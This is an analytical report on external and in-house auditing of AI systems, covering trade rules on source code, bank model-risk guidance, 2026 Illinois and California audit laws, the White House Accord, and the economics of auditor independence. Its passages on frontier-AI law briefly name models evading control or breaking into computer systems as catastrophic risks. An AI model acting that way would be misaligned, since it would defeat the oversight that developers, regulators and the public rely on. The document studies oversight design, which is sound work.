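Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries that the United Kingdom later joined, forbids members from requiring a company from another member to give access to its source code as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The rule covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. Companies may still agree by contract to provide source code, and governments may require changes to code to make it comply with the law.

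Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020, goes further because it is not limited to mass-market software. It also protects an "algorithm expressed in that source code", where an algorithm is a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem. The article expressly allows a regulator or court to require a company to preserve and hand over code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. Handing over the code does not end its trade-secret status.

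Suppose a Canadian software company sells its loan model to American banks. A US regulator investigating a complaint about the model could demand the code under the exception. The US would have more trouble defending a law that required the company to show its code to a private, accredited auditor every year before it could sell the model. The law would make access to code a condition of sale, the auditor is not a regulatory body, and a yearly review of every product is arguably not a "specific" investigation.

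The exception could be read less narrowly, since "inspection" and "examination" are broad words and bank examiners routinely inspect companies that nobody suspects of wrongdoing. It might apply if the regulator itself received the code and hired an auditor to read it. Both agreements also contain general exceptions for measures necessary for purposes such as safety or privacy, but the government would have to defend the measure as necessary, and an opponent could point to a less restrictive alternative.

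The clauses make source code harder to demand in advance, but they do not ban external audits. A standing audit duty that does not require source code avoids most of the problem, because an auditor could still test the loan model with pairs of applications, read the bank's documents and check its training data. Neither agreement defines "source code", so it is uncertain whether a model's weights, which no programmer wrote, would count.

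In *Algorithms Off-limits?* (2022), Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argued that trade clauses restricting access to source code would weaken accountability, because regulators and courts need that access to check whether software respects human rights and other public values. Supporters can reply that the USMCA exception was written for regulators and courts. That is a good answer for investigations that have already begun, but a weaker one for audits meant to find problems before anyone complains, and the exception does not help independent researchers, whom a government might want to give access by law. The CPTPP has no express exception for investigations, although its ban covers less software.

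The United States had promoted source-code clauses for years, but in October 2023 it withdrew support for one in the World Trade Organization (WTO) negotiations on electronic commerce, along with proposals on data flows and the location of data. The US Trade Representative's office said that many countries, including the United States, were still examining their approach to data and source code and needed room for that debate. The text negotiators settled on in July 2024 contained no source-code clause. The United States remained bound by the source-code clause in the USMCA.

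Such clauses have since returned in smaller agreements. The US trade agreement with Malaysia, signed in October 2025, bars Malaysia from requiring American companies to give access to their source code as a condition of doing business there. The EU's digital trade agreement with Singapore, signed in May 2025, also protects source code but allows regulators to inspect it. The EU evidently considers such a clause compatible with the inspection powers in its AI Act.

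### Banks and personal data

American banks have long reviewed their own models under supervision. The Federal Reserve's guidance SR 11-7, issued in 2011, called for "effective challenge", or critical analysis by objective, informed people who could identify a model's limits and get it changed. These reviewers were generally to be people who had neither developed nor used the model, but they could work for the same bank. The bank could also hire outsiders, provided someone on its staff understood and evaluated their work. If a supplier kept its code secret, the bank still had to check the model, relying more on testing how the model behaved when inputs changed and on comparing it with other models.

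This self-review was stricter than the one in Annex VI of the AI Act because it separated the checkers from the builders. A bank supervisor could also examine how the bank had done the work.

On 17 April 2026 three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with looser guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three, stated that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* adds that the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents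 but covers other AI models. It therefore still covers a conventional loan model, though smaller banks may conclude that it was not written for them.

China also lets companies audit themselves, but its regulators can order a company to hire an outside auditor. Rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China, in force since 1 May 2025, require organisations that handle personal information to audit their compliance with data-protection law, using either their own staff or a professional firm. Those that handle the data of more than 10 million people must do so at least every two years.

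The authorities can require an outside firm in three situations:

- they find serious risks, such as a severe lack of security measures;
- the organisation's handling of data may infringe the rights of many people;
- a security incident exposes, alters or destroys the data of at least a million people, or the sensitive data of at least 100,000.

The organisation must then give the firm the access it needs, send the report to the authorities and correct the problems. The firm must keep personal data and trade secrets confidential, and may not audit the same organisation more than three times in a row.

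These audits concern personal information, not AI in general. They do cover automated decisions, including whether the organisation assessed the effects in advance and whether the results are fair, so they could examine how the loan model treats a district. The arrangement reserves outside auditors for the cases that seem most serious. Its weakness is that the regulator must first learn of a problem, and for the two years between audits it may depend on what the company chooses to report.

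### The case for in-house audit

BSA, a trade association of software companies, set out the industry's arguments against compulsory outside audits in its 2024 paper *Enhancing AI Accountability*. The paper recommends internal impact assessments instead, in which a company examines and documents a system's risks. BSA does not object to voluntary outside audits. Many of the same arguments appear in comments that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected in 2023. Some of the facts behind these arguments have since changed.

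BSA argues that every outside auditor adds another place from which trade secrets or personal data can leak. A lender, for example, might have to send large numbers of customer records to a firm with worse security than its own. The risk is real, and at least one outside AI evaluator has had security incidents. But the argument depends on the auditor taking the records away. Under the AI Act, a notified body can examine training data through a remote connection, and OpenMined, a privacy technology group, suggested to NTIA that auditors should be able to ask specific questions without receiving the underlying data. The danger of leaks is a good reason to regulate how auditors get access, but not to do without outside auditors. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires yearly outside audits of the largest platforms.

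Cost supports exemptions or simpler audits for small firms, but has little bearing on the largest developers. The US Chamber of Commerce put the price of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars in a comment cited in NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024). A $300,000 audit would add 1% to the cost of a model that took $30 million to train, but could cost more than a small lender spent on its entire loan model. Another commenter, the Certification Working Group, called audit costs modest compared with the cost of development. Neither estimate comes from a survey of actual AI audits. In-house audits also take staff time. NTIA concluded that governments could manage the costs, for instance by building on companies' internal reviews and sharing the expense of developing standards.

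BSA's main objection was that auditors had no agreed rules for examining AI systems. It argued that lawmakers should not require outside audits until international standards existed. HRPA, a human-resources association, made the same argument about hiring software. ISO/IEC 42006, which BSA described as a draft, has since been published and fills part of the gap. But it is a standard for those who certify a company's management of AI, and there is still no general numerical limit on how differently a loan model may treat two districts.

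That remaining gap hurts in-house auditors just as much, because the bank's own staff have no agreed figure either, and nobody outside can see which figure they chose. The EU's rules on biometrics treat missing standards in the opposite way to BSA, requiring a provider without a recognised standard to follow to go to a notified body. The EU's approach seems right where a mistake could do serious harm, because vague rules give a company more freedom to interpret them in its own favour.

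There may also be too few qualified auditors. BSA expected that only a small number would understand complex AI systems, which could cause delays, and EU lawmakers had a similar concern in Recital 125. The shortage is still plausible, since some countries have few accredited certifiers. But companies that audit in-house compete for the same scarce people, and firms are unlikely to train auditors if no one is required to hire them. Protofect, another commenter, told NTIA that companies have few incentives to commission external audits unless a law or a customer demands them.

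The EU's rules could prolong the shortage. The 2026 amendments introduced a list of the kinds of AI system for which a notified body can seek designation, and apart from regulated products it covers only three kinds of biometric system. No organisation can therefore become a notified body for loan models, yet the Commission must consider the capacity of notified bodies before it requires outside assessment of such systems. The Commission can amend the list, and experience with biometrics may help, but somebody must first create demand for outside assessment.

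The best argument for in-house audit is that employees know more than outside auditors. BSA points out that they may already understand the product, have the technical skills and be able to consult colleagues from other fields. NTIA acknowledged that internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones at the time. Part of this advantage comes from companies' decisions about access, which the law can change. The European Commission can now demand the same access for its evaluators that employees have, though it can't give them an employee's familiarity with the company's files.

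BSA also proposes that regulators request a company's impact assessment when they investigate. This would protect secrets and cost little, but the regulator would see only the company's own account, and only after something had aroused suspicion. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) instead recommended that companies assess themselves and independent evaluators check those assessments, with legal requirements where necessary and possibly compulsory outside evaluation for the riskiest systems. Not all commenters from the AI industry agreed with BSA. OpenAI thought voluntary commitments were enough for things like testing before release, while Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail.

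## US laws of 2026 that provide for outside auditors

In 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require developers of the most powerful AI models to hire an outside auditor. California passed two laws that regulate AI auditors without requiring any company to use one, and six large AI companies promised the White House that they would bring in outsiders voluntarily. Nobody has yet carried out an audit under the new state laws, so they can be judged only by their wording.

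| Measure | Does it require an outside audit? | Who may carry one out |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028, for the largest developers | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer |
| California AB 1405 | No | From 2029, only registered auditors, if the audit concerns compliance with state law |
| California SB 813 | No | Sets no limit, but auditors with proven expertise can apply for a special status |
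| White House Accord | No, but the companies that signed it promised one | Not defined |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, twice a year, if Congress passes it | Organisations with a federal licence |

### The audit duty in Illinois

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit duty starts a year later. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) notes that the frontier AI laws of California and New York contain no such duty.

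The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. They must also have had revenue, together with their affiliates, of more than $500 million in the previous year.

The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The bank's loan model is outside the law because it is far too small and because unfair refusals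 of credit are not catastrophic in this sense.

From 2028 each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes, among other things, how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it protects the weights of unreleased models, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The auditor checks whether the company has met these duties and some related ones, such as publishing a report on each new model and not making misleading statements about risk.

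Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test its models for knowledge of biological weapons before every release. The auditor would look for results dated before each release, and would have to report a missing test as a material deviation. But the company decides what score is too dangerous, and the law does not require the auditor to judge whether that limit makes sense. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore pass the audit. The framework must also describe how the company uses third parties to assess the risks, but the law lets the company decide how much outside testing to use.

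The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety.

Illinois does not require auditors to hold a licence, register or obtain accreditation, so the state has no register from which to remove a firm that does poor work. The law does not limit how many years a developer can use the same auditor, or make staff wait before they move between the two. It does not expressly ban auditors from reviewing their own earlier work, although a firm that had helped to write the framework would struggle to claim the independence the law requires.

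### Who sees what in Illinois

The Illinois law requires a company to give its outside auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. The company may require the auditor to read the material on the company's premises and keep it confidential. It may also restrict note-taking and copying, and bar the auditor from keeping or removing material.

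These provisions suit an auditor who wants to read test records and minutes, but it is less clear how they help one who wants to test the model. They do not mention source code or weights, whereas the EU's rules on evaluating general-purpose models do. An auditor would have to argue that access to the model was "reasonably necessary" to establish whether the company had followed its framework. The security rules could also cause disputes. A ban on notes may be reasonable for a page describing a model's design but would make comparing thousands of test results very hard.

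The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the method and the kind of information they examined. A reader could therefore tell whether the auditor checked the test logs or only the policies.

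Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, and for five years afterward.

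The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can request access to the report, but the company may give them the same redacted copy. The law exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers evidently expected the state to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation. But the law does not provide for routine checks on whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing finding.

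The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a framework that Anthropic, which supported the Illinois bill, proposed in June 2026. An outside evaluator would publish a review of a developer's risk report, covering whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they concealed anything important. The evaluator could not disclose confidential details but would otherwise be largely free to criticise. Readers who trusted the evaluator could then judge the redactions without seeing the secrets.

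Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of that revenue. A developer can be penalized for skipping the audit or for breaking its own framework, so an honest auditor may produce evidence against its client. This gives the client a reason to choose a lenient auditor.

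A developer may be able to follow federal rules instead, but only if the state has designated a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are at least substantially equivalent, including compulsory independent audits.

### California's register of auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates auditors and places no duties on the companies they audit. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), concerns "covered AI audits", which examine the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency.

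If the bank paid a firm to check whether the loan model's controls complied with California's discrimination law, the firm would have to be on the register. But the bank does not have to commission an audit, and AB 1405 gives the firm no right to see the model, the code or the training records.

To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and provides contact details, any certifications, a description of its services, and a list of the California laws under which it conducts audits. It must also submit an operating procedure that names the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. It may redact trade secrets from that procedure. Registration does not involve an examination, and the agency publishes the entry with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor.

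The conflict-of-interest rules are more detailed than those in Illinois:

- An auditor may not audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit is allowed.
- It may not audit systems or controls that it materially helped to design, develop, implement or operate.
- It may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the company's employee in the past 12 months.
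- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on the audit.

The last rule is weaker than in earlier versions of the bill, which barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. An auditor can now start job negotiations the day after finishing, so the hope of an offer could still influence the findings. Licensed accountants and their firms can satisfy the conflict rules by following their profession's standards.

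Lawmakers also dropped a confidentiality clause. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an early version that barred auditors from disclosing a company's confidential information without written permission, except to comply with a court order, answer a regulator's official inquiry or consult another enrolled auditor. The final law leaves confidentiality largely to the contract, which could protect the bank's secrets equally well but might omit those exceptions.

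The final law requires the auditor to give its report to the company under audit, not to the public or the state. The report must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any material gaps in access. If the bank withheld its training records, the auditor would have to disclose that in the report, but a rejected applicant might never see it. Unless another law or a contract requires the findings to be shared with someone else, the audit resembles an in-house audit by a contractor, although the auditor must meet independence rules.

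The scope of the registration rule is not entirely clear. Read literally, the ban on unregistered audits could apply to a company's own audit department, because the definition of a covered audit does not mention outsiders. Lawmakers probably did not intend this, since the law defines an AI auditor as someone who works "on behalf of a third party". The rule might also affect audits for Illinois, because much of the Illinois law mirrors California's own law on frontier AI. An auditor examining a developer's controls for one state might therefore also be examining controls that the other requires.

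Under California's AB 1405, the agency will be able to remove a registered auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. The agency will also be able to refer the auditor to the attorney general. If the auditor is an accountant, the state's accountancy board will investigate instead. AB 1405 does not require companies to have audits. Illinois does require audits, but it has no register of auditors.

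### Independent verification organisations

SB 813 creates a more selective status, "independent verification organisation" (IVO), for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply, which criteria they must meet, and how they can lose the status.

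The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, its methods for assessing risk, and how it manages conflicts of interest. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the IVO's operations and management are independent of that company. Reasons for suspending an IVO may include false statements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity, the last of which matters to a company that fears an auditor will leak its secrets.

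Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report that summarises its standards and methods and discloses relevant changes in its governance or funding. The IVO can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information, but must describe the redactions and keep the redacted information for five years. These reports concern the IVO itself, so the law does not require it to publish what it finds at any particular AI company.

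SB 813 states that no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The original bill gave companies a stronger reason to take part. According to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI systems. If a certified system later injured somebody, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows the identified standards is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it. Companies therefore gain less from being audited, but they are also less likely to look for an easy certificate to protect themselves from lawsuits.

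### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control for frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into computer systems.
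2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

Under the accord, in-house and external auditors both report to directors instead of to the managers who run the controls. The in-house audit resembles the internal audit department that Gomez and colleagues proposed for frontier developers. Whether the public learns what the external auditor found may depend on the company.

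Signing the accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The same message recurs in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord allows for its measures to become law later. In its present form, it is unlikely to replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois accepts only federal rules that require independent audits.

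The accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. One company might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree on a scope that left out the main dangers. California's AB 1405 will forbid the first practice for covered audits but not the second, although the auditor will have to state the scope in the report.

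In early December the White House said the signatories would hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The companies also set dates in January for standards on controls and for reviews by their boards. If they keep to this timetable, they will choose their auditors before they settle the standards for the controls that those auditors will assess.

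### The federal draft

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Sponsors circulate a discussion draft for comment before they introduce a bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would require large frontier developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) twice a year and give it prompt access to unredacted materials, staff and records.

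The draft would fill several gaps in the Illinois law. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the IVOs, set their conflict-of-interest rules, and suspend or revoke the licences of those that broke the rules. The IVOs would assess whether a developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. The center would review the audit results and could refer problems to the US attorney general. Public reports would combine findings from several audits, so an outsider might learn less about an individual company than from a redacted Illinois report.

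### Why legislators wanted outside auditors

Illinois politicians argued that the state should act before a disaster and without waiting for Congress. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315, wanted safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Pritzker told reporters that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass a similar law because many of them were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported. These are reasons to regulate frontier AI in general. The argument for outside auditors is that a company's published framework gives little assurance if no one else can check whether the company follows it.

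California's legislators made that argument more directly. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, compared AI audits with financial audits, which improve transparency and reduce risk in capital markets. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the example of a booking program that American Airlines supplied to other airlines in the 1980s. The program listed American's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. An audit uncovered the practice, and the airline's president defended it as the competitive reason for building the system. Internal auditors could have found the practice too, but they would have reported it to managers who already knew and approved.

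McNerney said AI needed more oversight as the public learned of its possible dangers to humanity, according to CIO Dive. McNerney also wanted independent experts to set standards, because experts could revise them as the technology changed. A number written into a statute can become obsolete before the law takes effect.

California had repeatedly tried to require outside audits of AI, but by July 2026 it had enacted no audit requirement. An early version of its 2025 law on frontier AI would have made large developers hire an auditor every year, but the final law did not. Legislators removed similar requirements from bills on health care and companion chatbots, and Newsom vetoed another chatbot bill that had included one in an earlier version. Two more chatbot bills with annual audits were still before the legislature in July 2026. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle was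 uncertainty about who could audit, what standards they would use, and who would hold them to account. AB 1405 and SB 813 are meant to resolve that uncertainty first.

### Objections to the new laws

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups opposed AB 1405 in 2025. They argued that auditors should be certified professionals who follow clear standards, have a duty of confidentiality, and face consequences for misconduct. They called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and, like BSA, complained that standards were missing and resources were scarce.

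The final law addresses only some of this. Auditors now face conflict-of-interest rules and can lose their registration, but they do not need a certificate, and the statutory duty of confidentiality has been dropped. They must follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and the law does not supply any.

The description of the profession was exaggerated but not baseless. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc. But the Assembly committee named several firms that already audited AI, and said they existed largely because of New York City's law requiring audits of hiring software. This is some evidence that laws requiring audits lead firms to offer them, though it doesn't show how good those audits are.

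The Chamber made a different objection to an intermediate version of SB 813, which would have created a seven-member commission to set safety standards. It argued that no seven people could have the expertise to do this for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Lawmakers dropped the commission. The final law requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This brings in more expertise, but it also lets companies influence the criteria for the organisations that may assess them.

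TechNet, another trade association, warned of a patchwork of state laws. Ohio was considering its own IVO bill and Connecticut was considering a pilot scheme, so a company might face several definitions of best practice. Illinois's provision for equivalent federal rules would help, but only once such rules exist.

In August 2026 BSA argued that California should have decided where independent verification was necessary before creating a system to regulate the verifiers. It also feared that customers and courts would come to expect an IVO's approval even where another check would suit the risk better. Illinois largely avoids the first criticism because its law covers specific companies and dangers. The criticism applies more to California, which will have a register and an official designation while demand for audits remains uncertain. However, the trade groups had objected to audit duties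 partly because there was no system for regulating auditors, and lawmakers had to start with one or the other.

In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties organisation, accepts that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring wider expertise. But useful assessment also requires tests that reliably measure what the assessor intends, some idea of how people will use or misuse a system, and agreement on which risks matter, all of which CDT considers difficult. Independence does not solve these problems, because an auditor with no ties to the bank can still run a poor test of its loan model.

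Many participants in this debate have money at stake. The trade associations represent companies that might have to pay for audits and open their files. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if the accord's signatories had to hire accredited firms. The Assembly committee also cited a 2024 survey by KPMG, itself an audit firm, in which 91% of business leaders called regular audits the most effective practice for ensuring ethical AI. Anyone can check Desai's specific complaint by reading the two-page accord to see whether it defines an auditor, but the argument that accreditation makes AI audits more reliable needs evidence from people who do not sell accredited audits.

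## What theory says about access and independence

Reasoning alone can settle some questions about outside audits. It can show what follows if in-house auditors find more faults but outside auditors report more of those they find. It can also show why a company might get a lenient audit from a firm it pays, and which questions an outsider can answer without seeing inside a model. It cannot show how likely either kind of auditor is to find or report a fault.

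### Finding a fault and reporting it

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of a financial audit as the probability, in the market's estimation, that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. It is one of the two most cited definitions in the field, according to Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng in *Measuring Audit Quality*. Applied to AI, it gives

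P(fault disclosed) = P(found) × P(reported, once found)

Access mainly affects the first factor and independence the second. "Reported" here means reported to someone outside the company. The figures in this example are invented:

| Auditor | Finds the fault | Reports it, once found | Fault disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Outsider with queries only | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
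| Outsider with controlled access | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

The difference between in-house auditors and outsiders with queries only is too small to support either side. If in-house auditors reported 34% of what they found instead of 30%, they would do better than those outsiders. They would have to report 79% to match outsiders with controlled access.

The formula measures only disclosure and leaves out repair. If the bank quietly fixes half of what its own auditors find, the in-house audit removes a fault with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. An outsider who can only query the system could not match that, even if every disclosure led to a repair. Next year's loan applicants may care only about the repair, but applicants the bank has already refused need the disclosure. The formula also leaves out false alarms and the possibility of combining the audits, though an outsider with controlled access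 could read the in-house auditors' files.

### When the risk of a leak changes the ranking

Let f be the chance that the model has a serious fault, d the chance that the audit discloses it, and V the harm that disclosure would prevent. Let q be the chance that the audit leaks the company's secrets and L the loss if it does. The audit is then worth

f × d × V − q × L

Controlled access raises d from 0.27 to 0.63. If queries leak nothing, it is therefore the better choice as long as q × L is less than 0.36 × f × V.

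| Chance of a fault (f) | Chance of a leak (q) | Queries become the better choice if a leak costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 36 times the harm prevented |
| 10% | 1% | 3.6 times |
| 10% | 5% | 0.72 times |

The same comparison can therefore favour giving an outsider access to a bank's loan model but setting much tighter limits on access to a frontier model's weights, which thieves could use to harm the public. Precautions lower q. Casper and colleagues argue that confidentiality duties and penalties could reduce the risk from auditors to about that from employees. Employees may even pose the greater risk, since rival developers regularly try to recruit them.

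Deeper audits also cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest of their four assurance levels and $1 million or more at the second.

The company bears much of the loss from a leak, while its customers may bear the harm from the fault. The company therefore has reason to refuse access even when the formula favours granting it, which is an argument for letting someone else decide.

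### Why a paid auditor may be lenient

The invented example gave outsiders a 0.9 chance of reporting what they find, which is optimistic if the company chooses and pays them. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out an argument by DeAngelo that explains why. Invented prices make the argument easier to follow.

Suppose an audit costs the auditor $500,000 in the first year, while its staff learn how the company works, and $300,000 in each of the next two. Competing firms bid the fee down to $300,000 for the first year and $400,000 for each of the next two. The winner loses $200,000 in the first year and earns it back over the next two. If the company dismissed the auditor after the first year because of a critical report, the report could cost the auditor that $200,000, even under a rule like Illinois's that the fee may not depend on the result.

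An auditor's other clients give it a reason not to be lenient, because they may leave if somebody exposes a lenient report. An auditor with 20 such clients risks losing the other 19, worth $3.8 million, to keep one, so leniency is profitable only if the chance of exposure is below about 5%. DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms would be more independent. But only a few companies build frontier models, and an auditor with six clients risks only $1 million, so leniency is profitable if the chance of exposure is below 20%.

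Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated the learning effect the argument depends on. They also argued that companies may want a strict auditor because honest managers can use one to show investors that they are honest. This works only if investors can tell strict auditors from lax ones, and AI auditors have had little time to earn a reputation for strictness. Some evidence from accounting also counts against the theory. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that auditors did not treat their larger clients more leniently.

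Brundage and colleagues point out that even an evaluator funded by charitable grants has a reason to soften its conclusions, because it needs the developer's goodwill to get access to future models.

### Changing who chooses and who pays

If a regulator assigned auditors at random, a company could not choose a lenient one or threaten to replace a strict one. It could still influence the auditor by delaying access or by offering consultancy work afterwards.

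Under pooled fees, companies pay into a fund that pays the auditors, so no company pays its auditor directly. The alternatives to direct payment listed by Brundage and colleagues include regulator-run pools, industry levies, and payment by insurers or business customers. They don't recommend any of these yet, because evidence on how well they work is limited. It matters who runs the fund, since an industry body might prefer auditors who cause its members little trouble.

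Rotation limits how much future income one client can offer. By the end of the third year in the three-year example, the auditor has recovered its money and has no renewal to lose, because the rules forbid one. In the first year, it is as vulnerable to the threat of dismissal as before, unless the rules also prevent the company from dismissing it early. Each new auditor also starts without what the previous one learned, so it is less likely to find a fault.

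Liability makes leniency expensive only if the fault later comes to light. If that happens one time in ten, damages must exceed $2 million to outweigh the $200,000 the auditor gains by keeping the client. Liability also gives auditors a reason to search harder, though they may respond by writing vague reports or refusing risky clients.

None of these measures except liability rewards an auditor for looking hard. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators, whose role resembles an auditor's. Each regulator decides whether to pay for good detection methods, and the companies see that decision before choosing whether to develop AI safely. A flat government payment does not improve detection, because careless regulators receive it too. Paying regulators only when they catch unsafe companies also fails, because companies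 that face a careful regulator behave safely, so it catches nobody and earns nothing.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying private regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. The government must therefore be able to discover such misses itself, which is difficult when the regulators were hired for their greater expertise.

Higher fines on the company can lead the auditor to look closely less often without reducing violations. Suppose a developer gains $1 million by skipping a safety test and pays a $5 million fine if the auditor looks closely enough to notice. Skipping is unprofitable if the auditor looks closely more than 20% of the time. A close look costs the auditor an extra $100,000 and earns it $1 million if it catches a violation, so it is worthwhile only if the developer skips more than 10% of its tests. Neither side gains by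 changing course when the auditor looks closely 20% of the time and the developer skips 10% of its tests. If the fine doubled to $10 million, the auditor would look closely only 10% of the time, and the developer would still skip 10% of its tests.

If lawmakers double the fine, the auditor needs to look closely only 10% of the time to deter the developer, but the developer still skips 10% of its tests. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which studies AI models that check other models' work, calls this the "paradox of penalties" because the rate of violations depends on the auditor's costs and rewards, not on the fine. Better access can therefore reduce violations more than a bigger fine can. If it halves the cost of a close look, the developer skips only 5% of its tests. The result assumes that the auditor decides how closely to look, so it would hold less well if the law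 set the audit procedure.

### What queries can prove

An outsider can measure how differently a model treats two groups without reading its code. Suppose the auditor submits n applications from the district that complained about the bank's loan model and n from elsewhere. Each set is a random sample of that group's applicants, and the model approves about half of each group.

An approval rate p measured on n cases has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, which is 0.25/n when p is 0.5. The variances of two independent samples add up, so the gap between the rates has a variance of 0.5/n and a standard error of √(0.5/n). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. To keep that within 2 percentage points, the auditor needs

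1.96 × √(0.5/n) ≤ 0.02

n ≥ 0.5 × (1.96/0.02)² = 4,802

A margin of 2 points requires about 4,800 cases per group, or 9,600 in all. A margin of 1 point would require four times as many. With approval rates near 90%, about 1,730 per group would be enough for a margin of 2 points, because rates near 0% or 100% vary less from sample to sample.

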